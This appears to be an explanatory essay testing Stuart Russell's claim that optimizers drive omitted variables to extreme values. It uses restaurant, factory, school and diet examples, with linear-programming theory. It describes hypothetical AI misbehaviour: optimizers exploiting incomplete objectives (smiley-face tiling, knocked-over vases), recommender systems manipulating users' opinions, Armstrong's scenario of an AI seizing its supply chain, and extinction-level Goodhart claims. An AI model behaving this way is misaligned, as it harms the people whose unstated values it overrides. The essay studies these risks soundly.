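# Corner solutions and the claim that optimizers push omitted variables to extremes

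## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Optimization means choosing values for some variables to make a score as high or as low as possible. A corner solution is an optimal choice in which at least one variable is at the limit of what the problem allows. For example, a shipping line that minimizes only its fuel bill may find that its best plan has every ship sailing at the lowest speed its contracts permit. Speed is then at a corner, and the calculation leaves out the effect on customers waiting for the cargo.

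In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell generalized from cases like this one, warning that an optimizer will often push quantities left out of its score to extremes. Writers on the risks of AI have relied on the claim since, usually by quoting it. The claim is true of some systems but not others, and Russell's sentence gives no way to tell which.

### Russell's sentence

In November 2014, Edge.org published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier, and invited scientists and writers to comment. Lanier (2014) argued that fear of an AI takeover is a misdirection. A cheap killer drone does the same harm whether teenagers or an algorithm sent it, so he thought people should worry about the drone. Russell (2014), a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, disagreed in *Of myths and moonshine*. He was concerned about machines that make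 very good decisions, rather than about drones or machine consciousness. Here, "good" means good according to a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that a human designer has supplied and that may not match what people value.

Russell's claim concerns a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system, he wrote, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may dislike the result very much. He compared this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which someone gets exactly what they asked for. His point was that a competent optimizer with an incomplete objective can cause harm without malice or malfunction.

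Russell wrote "often" without giving a rate or the conditions under which the effect occurs, and he offered no proof. Earlier in the same comment, he wrote that the case for taking AI risk seriously required a convincing argument that the possibility was more than infinitesimal, but not a proof. That standard is fair for a short website comment, but it doesn't do much to help someone decide whether the claim applies to a particular warehouse scheduler.

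Russell uses "unconstrained" differently from textbooks. In *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a problem is unconstrained if the optimizer can choose any combination of real numbers. Russell calls a variable unconstrained if it does not appear in the objective. Such a variable can still have limits, and it needs them if "extreme" is to mean anything more definite than "very large". The term *omitted variable* avoids the confusion. It means a quantity that can change but does not appear in the objective.

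### Edge instantiation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a closely related problem "edge instantiation" and credits Russell's observation. He hypothesizes that for most goals people might write down for a very capable system, the highest-scoring outcome is at an odd edge of what is possible and looks nothing like what they had in mind.

The best-known example comes from a proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to give AIs the goal of making humans smile, with pictures of smiling people as training material. Yudkowsky replied that a universe tiled with molecular smiley faces would get the top score. With a fixed amount of matter, halving the diameter of each face makes room for eight times as many. Maximizing the number of faces therefore shrinks each one to the smallest size that still counts as a smile, even though size isn't part of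 the goal.

Yudkowsky's other main example is a machine that has to fill a cauldron. If its score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the workplace floods. The quantity pushed to an extreme is the water, which the objective includes. Russell's claim is about variables left out of the objective, while Yudkowsky's is about where the maximum lies, whatever the objective contains. The smiling faces are therefore an example of both claims, but the flood is an example only of Yudkowsky's.

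Yudkowsky also expects the problem to persist after simple repairs. If the machine is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms of material, the best remaining plan may be to build helpers that carry the water, which is another extreme. He also strengthens the claim he borrows from Russell, replacing "often" with a tendency that covers all the unconstrained aspects of a solution.

### Restatements and reception

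Russell kept the conclusion but dropped the mechanism. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which restates the programme of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the problem is that people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly. His example is software that selects social media content to maximize clicks or something close to clicks. Russell argues that it learns to make users more predictable in their clicking, which may contribute to polarization. A user's opinions are an omitted variable in this example, though he does not use the 2014 vocabulary.

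Russell (2022) wrote in *If We Succeed* that "all that is needed to assure catastrophe" is a highly competent machine and people with an imperfect ability to specify what they prefer. This conclusion is much stronger than the 2014 claim that the solution "may be" undesirable, and its premise no longer includes extreme values. As a remedy, the essay proposes machines that remain uncertain about human preferences. Such a machine will generally avoid changing attributes of the world whose value is unknown. In the 2014 setting, an omitted variable has a weight of zero, so any gain elsewhere justifies moving it. If the weight is unknown instead, the calculation often favours leaving the variable where it is.

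Other people mostly repeated Russell's original passage. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reproduced it in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017) as an argument for AI risk, without adding conditions. Doubts appeared on the forums where AI safety researchers write. In *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* (2021), Stuart Armstrong observed that it is "not immediately obvious" that the claim is true, particularly when the objective asks only for ordinary values, but argued that the danger can return even then. A later post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, rejected the claim for realistic cases because a machine ignorant of much of its environment would hold back. One commenter replied that Russell's point was "a straightforward claim from optimization theory". The poster searched online and looked through Boyd's textbook *Convex Optimization*,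 did not find the claim, and asked for a reference. By then, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, had proved a version with its conditions written out. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth quoted Russell's sentence as the intuition behind an argument and questioned whether those conditions are the right ones.

### A restaurant in two variables

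A small example can introduce most of the terms. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), the latest formal work on incomplete and distorted objectives, describes an AI agent that runs a restaurant kitchen on a fixed budget. The agent can buy cheap ingredients and serve many meals, or buy expensive ones and serve fewer meals to happier customers. The numbers that follow are invented.

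The *variables*, the quantities that can change, are the number of meals in an evening, *m*, and customer satisfaction, *s*, on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose each extra point of satisfaction uses money that would have bought ten meals, so that *m* + 10*s* can be at most 150. That limit is a *constraint*, as are the limits of 0 and 10 on satisfaction and the requirement that *m* can't be negative.

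On a graph with meals on the horizontal axis and satisfaction on the vertical axis, the combinations that meet every constraint form a four-sided region called the *feasible set*, which includes its edges. Its boundary runs along the bottom from 0 to 150 meals, slopes up and to the left to 50 meals at satisfaction 10, then runs straight left to the vertical axis.

The *objective* is the function that the optimizer tries to maximize or minimize. Here it is the number of meals alone, so Russell's *n* is two and his *k* is one. From anywhere on the sloping edge, the optimizer can gain ten meals for each point of satisfaction it gives up, until satisfaction reaches 0 and the kitchen makes 150 meals. That point is a corner solution. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* explains that at the best point of an unconstrained problem, movement is possible both forwards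 and backwards in every direction, so the slope of the objective must be zero there. At a corner, the slope need not be zero. In this example, the exchange rate is still ten meals per point when satisfaction reaches 0, and the optimizer stops only because satisfaction can't go any lower.

The owner presumably cares about satisfaction as well as the number of meals. In this example, the *true utility*, the function that scores everything the owner wants, is meals multiplied by satisfaction, a rough measure of total enjoyment. The number of meals is a *proxy* for it, an objective used in its place. True utility is zero at 150 meals, where the proxy is highest. It is greatest at 75 meals and satisfaction 7.5, where it equals 562.5. That is an *interior solution*, because neither variable is at its own upper or lower limit. The budget is still a *binding constraint*, because all the money is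 spent and a larger budget would improve the result. Mathematicians would not call a point on the edge of the region interior, but economists do, and their usage is the one that matters for Russell's claim.

According to *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023), turning a real decision into a mathematical problem involves value judgements, and whoever does it can leave out things of value. Satisfaction was left out of the objective here, but a modeller can also include a value as a constraint. If the owner requires satisfaction of at least 6, the optimizer returns 90 meals and satisfaction of exactly 6. The omitted variable is still at a limit, but the owner chose that limit.

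The same picture shows why edge instantiation is the wider idea, since the best point can be a corner even when the objective omits no variable. If the objective becomes *m* + 5*s*, it rises with both meals and satisfaction. But each extra point of satisfaction adds 5 to the score and requires ten fewer meals, which subtracts 10, so the best point is still 150 meals and satisfaction 0. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with their own restaurant, where an objective that increases with both meals and satisfaction can still peak where no satisfaction remains.

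### Three readings

People who quote Russell's sentence can mean at least three things by it, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The weakest reading is that an omitted variable *may take any value*. Add background music to the restaurant, with a volume from 0 to 10, and suppose that it costs nothing and has no effect on how many meals the kitchen can serve. Then 150 meals get the same score whether the volume is 0, 4 or 10. The objective neither prevents a volume that would hurt the diners' ears nor favors any volume over another. This follows from omission alone, provided the variable is separate from everything the objective counts. A system could still return an extreme volume, but the cause would be something other than the objective.

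Russell's wording makes the stronger claim that the variable *is driven to a limit*. In the example, this happens to satisfaction but not to music, although the objective omits both. Satisfaction falls because lowering it allows more meals. There is no reason to expect an omitted variable to reach its limit unless lowering it improves the objective and remains worthwhile all the way to that limit.

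In arguments about AI risk, the most important reading of the claim is that the result *ends up disastrous*. Showing this requires a further fact about what people value, which cannot be derived from the proxy. In the kitchen example, the proxy and the corner can stay the same while the harm varies with what the owner cares about. If true utility is meals times satisfaction, it falls to zero at the corner. If it is *m* + 12*s*, the corner scores 150 out of a possible 170, a loss of about 12 percent. If it is *m* + 5*s*, the corner is what the owner would have chosen, so leaving out satisfaction does no harm. Neth therefore treats the claim that the limit is bad as a separate premise that needs its own support.

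*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) formulates a claim far more extreme than the restaurant example. "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" holds that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. It is named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The claim belongs with the third reading but requires much more than a corner solution, including a system with enough power over the world to cause extinction.

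Some of the disagreement about Russell's sentence comes from people switching between these readings. In the forum exchange about caution, the commenter and the author could both be right, because the commenter was defending a statement about the solutions of a mathematical problem and the author was denying a prediction about how a real machine would behave.

### What to ask of a particular system

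Somebody with a real system and a real omitted variable has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

1. Does moving the omitted variable make a better score possible, as satisfaction does and music does not?
2. Does the shape of the problem put the best point at a corner, or do the gains run out somewhere in the middle?
3. How much true utility disappears at that limit, and how low does the limit go?
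4. If several solutions tie for best, which one does the algorithm return?
5. Does the system choose once, or does it steer something over time with controls that can run at full power or not at all?
6. Did a person write the objective down, or did a neural network learn it from examples?
7. In which units, and compared with what range, is the value extreme?
8. Does the solution stay at the corner if the data are slightly wrong?
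9. What happened where people had already optimized this way by hand, as companies did when they cut the spare stock out of their supply chains?
10. What would keep the solution away from the corner, and how much of the objective would that cost?

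## Checking whether the omitted variable is tied to the objective

Leaving a variable out of the objective means only that the variable doesn't directly affect the score, as with the volume of the music in the restaurant. Optimization pushes the variable towards a limit only if moving it makes a better score possible, or if something that raises the score also moves the variable.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The vase isn't part of the reward, so the robot will probably knock it over if that is the most effective way through. They warned that such a system might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task. A vase on a shelf at the far end of the room is also missing from the reward, but breaking it wouldn't get the box across any sooner.

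An invented factory makes it possible to put numbers on the difference. It makes *w* widgets at a cost of 2 each and spends *s* on safety, out of a budget of 100:

2*w* + *s* ≤ 100, with *w* ≥ 0 and *s* ≥ 0.

The objective is *w* alone, and fractions of a widget count. Safety spending is the omitted variable.

### Competition for the same money

The best plan is *w* = 50 and *s* = 0. Spending 10 on safety would leave enough for 45 widgets, and spending 40 would leave enough for 30. The objective doesn't penalize safety, but safety falls to zero because money spent on it can't be spent on widgets.

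This exchange rate is called the constraint's *shadow price*. It is the amount by which the best achievable objective would rise if the constraint were one unit looser. Raising the factory's budget from 100 to 101 would let it make 50.5 widgets instead of 50, so the shadow price of money is half a widget. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London describe the shadow price of a raw material as the price a firm would pay for one more unit of it.

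Each unit of safety uses one unit of money and adds nothing to the widget count, so it reduces output by half a widget. Optimization software often reports this figure as the "reduced cost". LINDO's *Analyzing Solutions*, a chapter of a software manual, defines an activity's reduced cost as the value of the resources it uses, at their shadow prices, minus its contribution to the objective. For safety, that is 1 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

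Competition can also push a variable up. Suppose each widget produces 3 units of smoke, and the objective omits smoke too. The best plan then produces 150 units of smoke, the most the budget allows, and avoiding each unit would mean making a third of a widget fewer. Clean air competes with widgets in this example. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves a general result for attributes that compete in this way.

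### When there is money to spare

Now suppose customers order only 30 widgets and the factory can't make more than that. Thirty widgets cost 60, which leaves 40. The factory can spend any amount from 0 to 40 on safety and still make 30 widgets, so all these plans are equally good. The algorithm determines which one the software returns.

Safety and widgets still draw on the same budget, but within this range they don't compete for it. The shadow price of money has dropped to zero, because an extra unit would only add to the unspent 40. In general, a constraint with room left in it has a shadow price of zero, a rule the Queen Mary notes call "complementary slackness".

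Safety and widgets still compete for money at higher levels of safety spending. Spending 60 on safety would leave enough for only 20 widgets. They can also start competing again if orders rise. At 45 orders, the widgets cost 90 and at most 10 is left. A factory that had spent 40 on safety for years without reducing its output would now have to cut that by 30 to reach the best score. Nobody could have predicted the cut from the factory's past behaviour, even though the objective had stayed the same.

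It is tempting to conclude that a modest target makes an optimizer safe. Armstrong's post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* explains why that may fail when output varies by chance. Suppose the score is −(*w* − 30)², which is highest at exactly 30 widgets. The average score works out as

−(variance of *w*) − (average of *w* − 30)².

A factory that makes 30 widgets on average can therefore still improve its score by making its output steadier. Suppose breakdowns give output a variance of 16, and each unit of money spent on backup machines lowers the variance by 0.4. Spending the spare 40 units this way brings the variance to exactly zero. Each unit spent on safety instead would lower the score by 0.4 points, so the best plan again has *s* = 0. Armstrong takes the argument much further, to an AI that seizes control of its supply chain to make its output more certain. That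 scenario requires an AI with the power to do this, but the factory example requires only random breakdowns and something to buy that prevents them.

### When the omitted variable helps

Some omitted variables help achieve the objective. Suppose the factory's output equals its workers' daily hours of work multiplied by their hours of rest. If they work *h* hours and rest for the remainder of the day, output is *h*(24 − *h*), which is zero if they never work or never rest. The best plan is 12 hours of each, for an output of 144. Rest isn't part of the instruction to maximize output, but the best plan still includes plenty of it because exhausted workers produce less.

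Someone defending Russell's sentence could reply that this objective does depend on rest, so rest was never omitted. That is a fair reading of the mathematics, but it would mean that nobody could apply the claim without first knowing everything that affects the objective. That reading would also exclude Russell's own later example of social media, since users' opinions affect how often they click. People who use the claim usually call a variable omitted if the designer failed to mention it, and rest is omitted in that sense.

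A variable can be useful to the objective and still end up at an uncomfortable level. Twelve hours of rest maximizes output, but the workers might want more. The benefit can also be too small to keep the variable from going to an extreme. If output were hours worked multiplied by the sum of 30 and the hours of rest, it would be highest, at 720, with 24 hours of work and no rest. One hour of rest would lower it to 713, because the added productivity wouldn't make up for the lost hour of work.

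Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned the idea of a useful input into a formal test. They draw the system as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A system can have an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through the variable, to its objective. Their example is a recommender system like Russell's, where the chain runs from posts through users' opinions to clicks. They suggest breaking the chain by rewarding the system not for actual clicks but for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences.

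Applied to the factory, the test identifies rest but misses safety spending. Safety spending has no effect on output in this example, so no chain runs from it to widgets, yet the best plan still sets it to zero. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that every optimal policy may affect a variable in a particular way even when there is no incentive to control it. Their diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, so they can't be used to distinguish 12 hours of rest from none.

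The same gap limits a proposed remedy. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training a system to ignore any benefit it gets through a sensitive variable, such as a person's political beliefs. The system then has no incentive to manipulate the variable, but may still change it systematically as a side effect. The method therefore requires the variable to be "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. The paper compares such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. A safety budget is not stable in this sense, because an optimizer can empty it just by spending the money elsewhere.

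### Testing a model by solving it repeatedly

With a working model, there is a simple way to find out which relation holds. Fix the omitted variable at several values across its range, solve the whole problem again each time, and record the best objective. For safety spending, the results are:

| Safety spending fixed at | Most widgets, unlimited orders | Most widgets, orders stop at 30 |
|---|---|---|
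| 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, every increase in safety reduces widget output, so the best plan pushes safety down to its lower limit. If output had risen throughout, the best plan would have pushed safety to its upper limit. The last column is flat up to 40 and then falls, so all levels up to 40 are equally good for the objective. Anyone who tried only 0 and 20 would have missed the fall. For rest fixed at 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours, the best output is 0, 108, 144, 108 and 0. When output peaks in the middle like this, the best plan keeps the variable away from both ends.

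The problem has to be solved again each time. Suppose orders are unlimited and a plan starts with 30 widgets and no safety spending. Raising safety spending to 40 while holding widgets at 30 leaves the score unchanged, so safety spending looks unrelated to the score. The cost appears only when the number of widgets can change, because the same money could have paid for 20 more.

A shadow price can't replace the test, because it describes only small changes around one solution. In *Optimization Tradecraft*, Brown and Rosenthal (2008) drew on hundreds of consulting projects. They called textbook sensitivity analysis "bunk" for most real decisions and advised solving many variations of the model instead. They estimated that better algorithms alone had made solvers at least 10,000 times faster over the previous 15 years, so the extra runs usually take little computing time.

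A more serious weakness is that the test is run on the model rather than the factory. Suppose the modeller left safety out of the budget as well as the objective, so that the only constraint is 2*w* ≤ 100. The best plan would be 50 widgets at every level of safety spending, and this flat result would look reassuring. In the factory, those 50 widgets would use the whole budget and leave nothing for safety. Before running the test, someone has to add the omitted variable to the model, along with the money, time or space it uses.

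### What practitioners leave out

Omissions are a familiar problem for professional builders of optimization models. In *Fixing Improperly Working Models*, McCarl and Spreen (1997) list "omitted constraints or variables" first among the reasons a mathematically optimal solution can be unrealistic. The other reasons are errors in the numbers or the algebra. They don't say which reason is most common, so the list doesn't show how often omission is to blame.

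Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 developers of optimization models. One of them, a transportation analyst, said that from the customer's point of view, "99% of the time, something was not included in the model." The customer would call a plan impossible and mention a rule that nobody had told the analyst about. The 99% is one person's figure of speech, but seven of the 15 described finding missing requirements by showing draft solutions to experts. These accounts are good evidence that first models are incomplete. They are much weaker evidence that optimizers push omitted variables to extremes, since a plan can break an unstated rule without putting anything at a limit.

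George Dantzig, who invented the standard method for solving linear problems, had an experience much closer to Russell's claim. *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) describes how he tried to plan his own weight-loss diet by computer in the early 1950s. The model chose from more than 500 foods and kept him under 1,500 calories a day. To avoid going hungry, he had it maximize the weight of his food, not counting water. One of its first menus included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. The nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. When he asked his doctor why, the doctor said that most people had enough sense not to eat too much.

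Salt was an omitted variable here, and it rose because it came with a food that scored well, just as smoke came with the factory's output. Dantzig capped the bouillon cubes at three a day. The next menu called for two pounds of bran, and after he capped that, the computer replaced it with two pounds of molasses. Each cap limited one food and left the objective unchanged. An earlier menu included 500 gallons of vinegar because of a data error, not an omission. The data source had listed vinegar as containing no water.

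A variable can also be tied to the objective through several steps. McCarl and Spreen describe a model farm that grows no soybeans, where forcing in a single acre would cost $2,480. The main cost is the land, which has a shadow price of $2,680 an acre because it can grow corn. Selling the soybeans would recover only $300 of that, and growing them would cost another $100. Corn sells for $2.50 a bushel, but the model values it at $24 as feed for hogs. The hogs are so valuable because of a deliberate error in the data, which gives each one a yield of 1,000 pounds of pork. Tracing shadow prices back this way shows what is holding a variable at its limit, even when the cause seems unrelated.

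A variable can also go to an extreme when it is in the objective. *Dealing with Models that are Unbounded* (2020), a guide from the modelling software company GAMS, gives an example in which each unit of one product earns 3 and requires one unit of an input that costs 1. Neither quantity has a limit. When the modeller adds an artificial cap of ten billion, both rise to ten billion, even though the objective subtracts the input's cost. A third quantity, which has its own limit and no connection to the other two, stays at 20.

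### Random choices among many variables

Some omitted variables will give a flat result across their whole range. If there are many of them and nothing else determines their values, chance alone can produce an extreme. Suppose that each of *n* variables takes a random value, independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. Count a value as extreme if it lands in the lowest 1% or the highest 1%. Each variable has a 98% chance of avoiding both ends, so the chance that at least one of them is extreme is

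1 − 0.98ⁿ.

That is 2% for one variable, 18% for ten, just over half for 35 and about 87% for 100.

This lends some support to Russell's "often", since the plans of a large organization affect far more than 100 things. But it doesn't make any particular variable likely to be extreme. Each still has a 2% chance, so on average only two of the 100 would be extreme. If people care about five of the 100, the chance that at least one of them is extreme is just under 10%. These odds also don't depend on optimization. They would be the same if someone set the variables by rolling dice, and a more capable optimizer wouldn't raise them. Under competition, by contrast, a more capable optimizer gets closer to the plan with no safety spending.

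The calculation also assumes that something sets every variable anew. A system that changes only what it has a reason to change would produce no new extremes this way. But assuming independent draws can understate the problem when variables share a resource. Suppose 100 omitted items divide the factory's spare 40 among themselves, with every possible division equally likely. Each item's share can range from 0 to 40, but the average is 0.4. The chance that a given item falls in the lowest 1% of its range is about 63%, even though none of the items competes with widgets.

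A random value can do harm without being extreme. Amodei and colleagues argued that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. If a system picked an office's temperature at random between −20 and 60 degrees Celsius, the room would be uncomfortable about nine times out of ten, and most of those uncomfortable temperatures would be far from both limits.

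## Checking the shape of the problem: when the best point is a corner

Competition pushes an omitted variable towards a limit, but the gains may run out before the variable reaches it. Whether they do depends on how the objective curves and on the shape of the feasible set.

Suppose a school has 100 hours of extra lessons a week to divide among maths, reading and sport. With *a*, *b* and *c* for the hours of each, the constraint is

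*a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 100,

and none of the three can be negative. The school wants as many exam points as possible, and there is no exam in sport. If each hour of maths adds 2 points and each hour of reading adds 1, the objective is 2*a* + *b*. This objective is *linear*, because an hour of a subject adds the same number of points however many hours came before it.

The feasible set is a pyramid with four vertices. One vertex is no lessons, which scores 0. The others are 100 hours of maths (which scores 200), 100 hours of reading (100) and 100 hours of sport (0). The maths vertex has the highest score of the four, and no mixture of subjects can score higher.

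### Why some best point is a vertex

The school is a case of a general theorem. If the objective is linear and the feasible set is bounded and has flat sides, then at least one best point is a vertex. The proof starts from any best point and walks to a vertex without losing any score:

1. If the best point is a vertex, there is nothing to prove. If not, it is the midpoint of two other feasible points, so it is possible to move a little way along the line between them in both directions.
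2. A linear objective changes at a constant rate along a line. If it rose in either direction, the starting point would not have been the best. So it stays the same in both.
3. Every constraint that was binding at the start stays binding along the line. Moving away from a flat limit in one direction would mean crossing it in the other, and both directions are feasible.
4. Keep going one way. Because the set is bounded, the line must run into a limit that was not binding before. The point where it does so is as good as the first and has an extra binding constraint.
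5. Repeat from there. Each round removes at least one independent direction of movement, and a problem with *n* variables has only *n* of them, so the walk ends at a vertex.

Yang's lecture-notes chapter *LP Formulation and Geometry* illustrates the same result geometrically. All the plans with a given score lie on a flat sheet. If the sheet slides across the feasible set towards better scores, the last part of the set it touches is a vertex, or an edge or side that contains vertices.

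The theorem guarantees that at least one of the best points is a vertex, but other points may be equally good. If an hour of reading also added 2 points, every division of the 100 hours between maths and reading would score 200, including 50 and 50, which is not a vertex. Gurobi's *Instability and the Geometry of Optimization Problems*, a chapter from the manual of a commercial solver, describes it as a common beginner's mistake to believe that problems have just one solution. In staff scheduling, for example, the cost usually depends on how many people work each day, not which people, so different schedules can cost the same.

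The set must also be bounded to guarantee a best point. A school with unlimited hours could always add another hour of maths, so it would have no best plan. Some problems on unbounded sets still have a best point. A family could buy any amount of food, but buying more raises the bill, so there is still a cheapest adequate diet.

Finally, some flat-sided sets have no vertices. Suppose *a* must lie between 0 and 100 and an omitted variable can be any positive or negative number. The feasible set is a strip that never ends in either direction. MIT's *Week 2 Lecture Notes* prove that a non-empty flat-sided set lacks vertices only if it contains a straight line that is endless both ways. Along such a line, a linear objective either improves forever in one direction, so there is no best plan, or stays constant, so every point on the line is equally good. Most practical models avoid this by requiring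 every variable to be zero or more, which rules out endless lines.

### A vertex can leave a variable in the middle of its range

A vertex is an extreme point of the whole feasible set, but an individual variable can be far from its own limits there. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that optimization pushes every variable to an extreme.

Suppose someone wants to walk as far east as possible without leaving a park. Their north–south position is the omitted variable. If the park is a diamond with its corners at the four points of the compass, they end up at the eastern corner, halfway between the park's northern and southern limits. The objective is linear, the sides are straight and the solution is a vertex, but the omitted variable is in the middle of its range. If the park is instead a triangle whose easternmost corner is also its northernmost, they end up at the park's northern limit.

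The vertex theorem is therefore not enough to establish Russell's claim. In the diamond, someone walking south from the northern corner can get further east, but only up to the halfway point. At the school, cutting sport makes room for more maths until no sport is left. Solving the problem again at several fixed values of the omitted variable, as in the factory example, would distinguish the two cases.

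### Why few constraints leave most variables at zero

The constraints in problems about dividing up resources make zeros common. With *n* variables, a vertex needs *n* independent binding constraints. If there are *m* shared constraints, such as a budget, and each variable has a lower limit of zero, then at least *n* − *m* of the binding constraints must be variables at zero, so at most *m* variables can be above zero. The school has three variables and one shared constraint, and at its best vertex only maths gets any hours.

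The first large test of Dantzig's method for solving linear problems was of this kind. The economist George Stigler had looked for the cheapest way to meet nine nutritional requirements using 77 foods, at 1939 prices. No exact method was available, so he narrowed the list by hand. According to the blog Conversable Economist, he discarded a food whenever he could find a mixture of others that was better in every respect. His diet cost $39.93 a year.

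In 1947 Jack Laderman of the US National Bureau of Standards had nine clerks solve the problem exactly, using hand-operated desk calculators. According to Dantzig, the work took about 120 man-days and gave a cost of $39.69, 24 cents below Stigler's. By Yang's formula, a problem of this size can have up to about 460 billion vertices, too many for the clerks to check one by one. Dantzig's simplex method avoids most of them by moving from each vertex to a better neighbour.

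With 77 foods and nine requirements, a vertex can include at most nine foods. Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem*, a tutorial that solves the problem with modern software, finds a diet with only five:

| Food | Dollars a year, at 1939 prices |
|---|---|
| Dried navy beans | 22.28 |
| Wheat flour | 10.77 |
| Cabbage | 4.09 |
| Spinach | 1.83 |
| Beef liver | 0.69 |

The total is $39.66, slightly below the 1947 figure. Five of the nine requirements are binding: calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C. Together with the 72 foods at zero, they make the 77 binding constraints that a vertex needs. The other four nutrients are above their minimums, with iron at five times the requirement. At the listed price, the beans come to a little over a pound a day, dry weight.

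Smaller problems can have even more extreme solutions. In AMPL's *Diet and Other Input Models*, a tutorial from a modelling software company, the cheapest feasible diet is 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese and none of the other seven foods.

All 77 of Stigler's foods were in his objective, since each one costs money, and 72 still went to zero. A variable at its limit is therefore poor evidence that it was left out of the objective. Stigler did leave out taste and variety, and he wrote of the minimum-cost diets that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." Diets designed by professional dieticians cost two or three times as much, which he attributed to their taking account of considerations like taste and variety.

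### Increasing returns

Corners become even more likely if each hour is worth more than the one before. Suppose exam points are *a*² + *b*², because pupils who already know a lot about a subject learn more from the next lesson. Then 100 hours of either subject scores 10,000, while 50 hours of each scores only 5,000.

An objective like this is *convex*, meaning its score at any weighted average of two points is no higher than the same weighted average of their scores. A short proof in the lecture notes *Solutions of Linear Programs* shows why a convex objective has a best point at a vertex. Every point in a bounded, flat-sided set is a weighted average of vertices. By convexity, its score is at most the weighted average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest of those scores. So the best vertex scores at least as well as any other point.

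The German mathematician Heinz Bauer extended the result to sets with curved sides. Bachir (2018), in *Extension Of The Bauer's Maximum Principle For Compact Metrizable Sets*, states it for convex, compact sets. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. In ordinary space, "compact" means that the set is bounded and includes its own edge. A continuous convex objective on such a set reaches its maximum at an extreme point, which is any point that is not the midpoint of two others in the set. Every point on the edge of a circle is extreme. By Bauer's principle, the walker in a round park finishes somewhere on the edge, but still halfway between north and south.

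The principle also covers some objectives with diminishing returns. According to *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026), a paper on contest theory, the objective only needs to be quasiconvex, meaning that between any two points it never rises above the higher of its values at those points. Suppose the school's exam score is √(2*a* + *b*), so that each extra point of raw knowledge adds less to the score than the last. This function is quasiconvex, and the best plan is still 100 hours of maths, because taking the square root doesn't change the order of the scores.

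### Diminishing returns

For the best plan to spread the hours out, returns have to diminish separately for each subject. Suppose the score is √*a* + √*b*. One hundred hours of maths scores 10, while 50 hours each of maths and reading scores about 14.1, which is the maximum. If maths counts double, making the score 2√*a* + √*b*, the best plan is 80 hours of maths and 20 of reading. These objectives are *concave*, the opposite of convex, which means that a mixture of two plans scores at least as high as the same mixture of their scores.

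The general rules for finding such points are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, after the three mathematicians who worked them out. For the school, they use the shadow price of an hour in points, written λ. At a best plan:

- λ is zero or more, and it is zero if any hours are left over;
- a subject that gets some hours has a slope equal to λ, where the slope is the rate at which an extra hour of that subject alone adds points;
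- a subject that gets no hours has a slope of λ or less.

With √*a* + √*b*, the slope for maths is 1/(2√*a*), which is about 0.07 at 50 hours. The slope for reading is the same, so moving an hour between them gains nothing. Sport has a slope of zero, which is less than 0.07, so it gets no hours.

The same reasoning applies whatever the formula for maths and reading. An omitted variable has a slope of zero because it isn't in the objective. If it uses up hours, the second condition allows it to be given time only when λ is also zero, meaning that an extra hour wouldn't raise the score. This also follows without calculus, because if one more hour of maths or reading would raise the score, any plan that includes an hour of sport can be improved by moving that hour to that subject.

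Diminishing returns therefore spread resources only among the variables that the objective includes. Sport gets zero hours whether the school's other hours are split 100 and 0 or 50 and 50, even though the second split might look more balanced.

Even a variable that appears in the objective can stay at zero if returns on the other variable diminish too slowly. Suppose the score is 2*a* − *a*²/400 + *b*. The slope for maths falls as the hours increase, but after 100 hours it is still 1.5, while the slope for reading is only 1, so reading gets no hours.

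The conditions are also less reliable when the objective isn't concave. With *a*² + *b*², spending 50 hours each on maths and reading satisfies all of them, because both slopes are 100 and the slope for sport is zero. But this is the worst way to divide 100 hours between the two subjects. When the objective is concave and the limits are flat, any plan that satisfies the conditions is a best plan.

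A diet problem in the NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimization, illustrates the conditions when variables also have upper limits. The goal is to get at least 2,000 calories as cheaply as possible from corn, milk and bread, with at most ten servings of each. There is also a vitamin A requirement, which the solution exceeds. The cheapest diet has 10 servings of milk, 10 of bread and 1.94 of corn. The shadow price of a calorie is a quarter of a cent. At that price, the 72 calories in a serving of corn are worth 18 cents, and the serving costs 18 cents, so corn can stay between its limits. A serving of milk has about 30 cents' worth of calories and costs 23 cents, and a serving of bread has about 16 cents' worth and costs 5, so both rise to their upper limits.

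### When the objective has had enough

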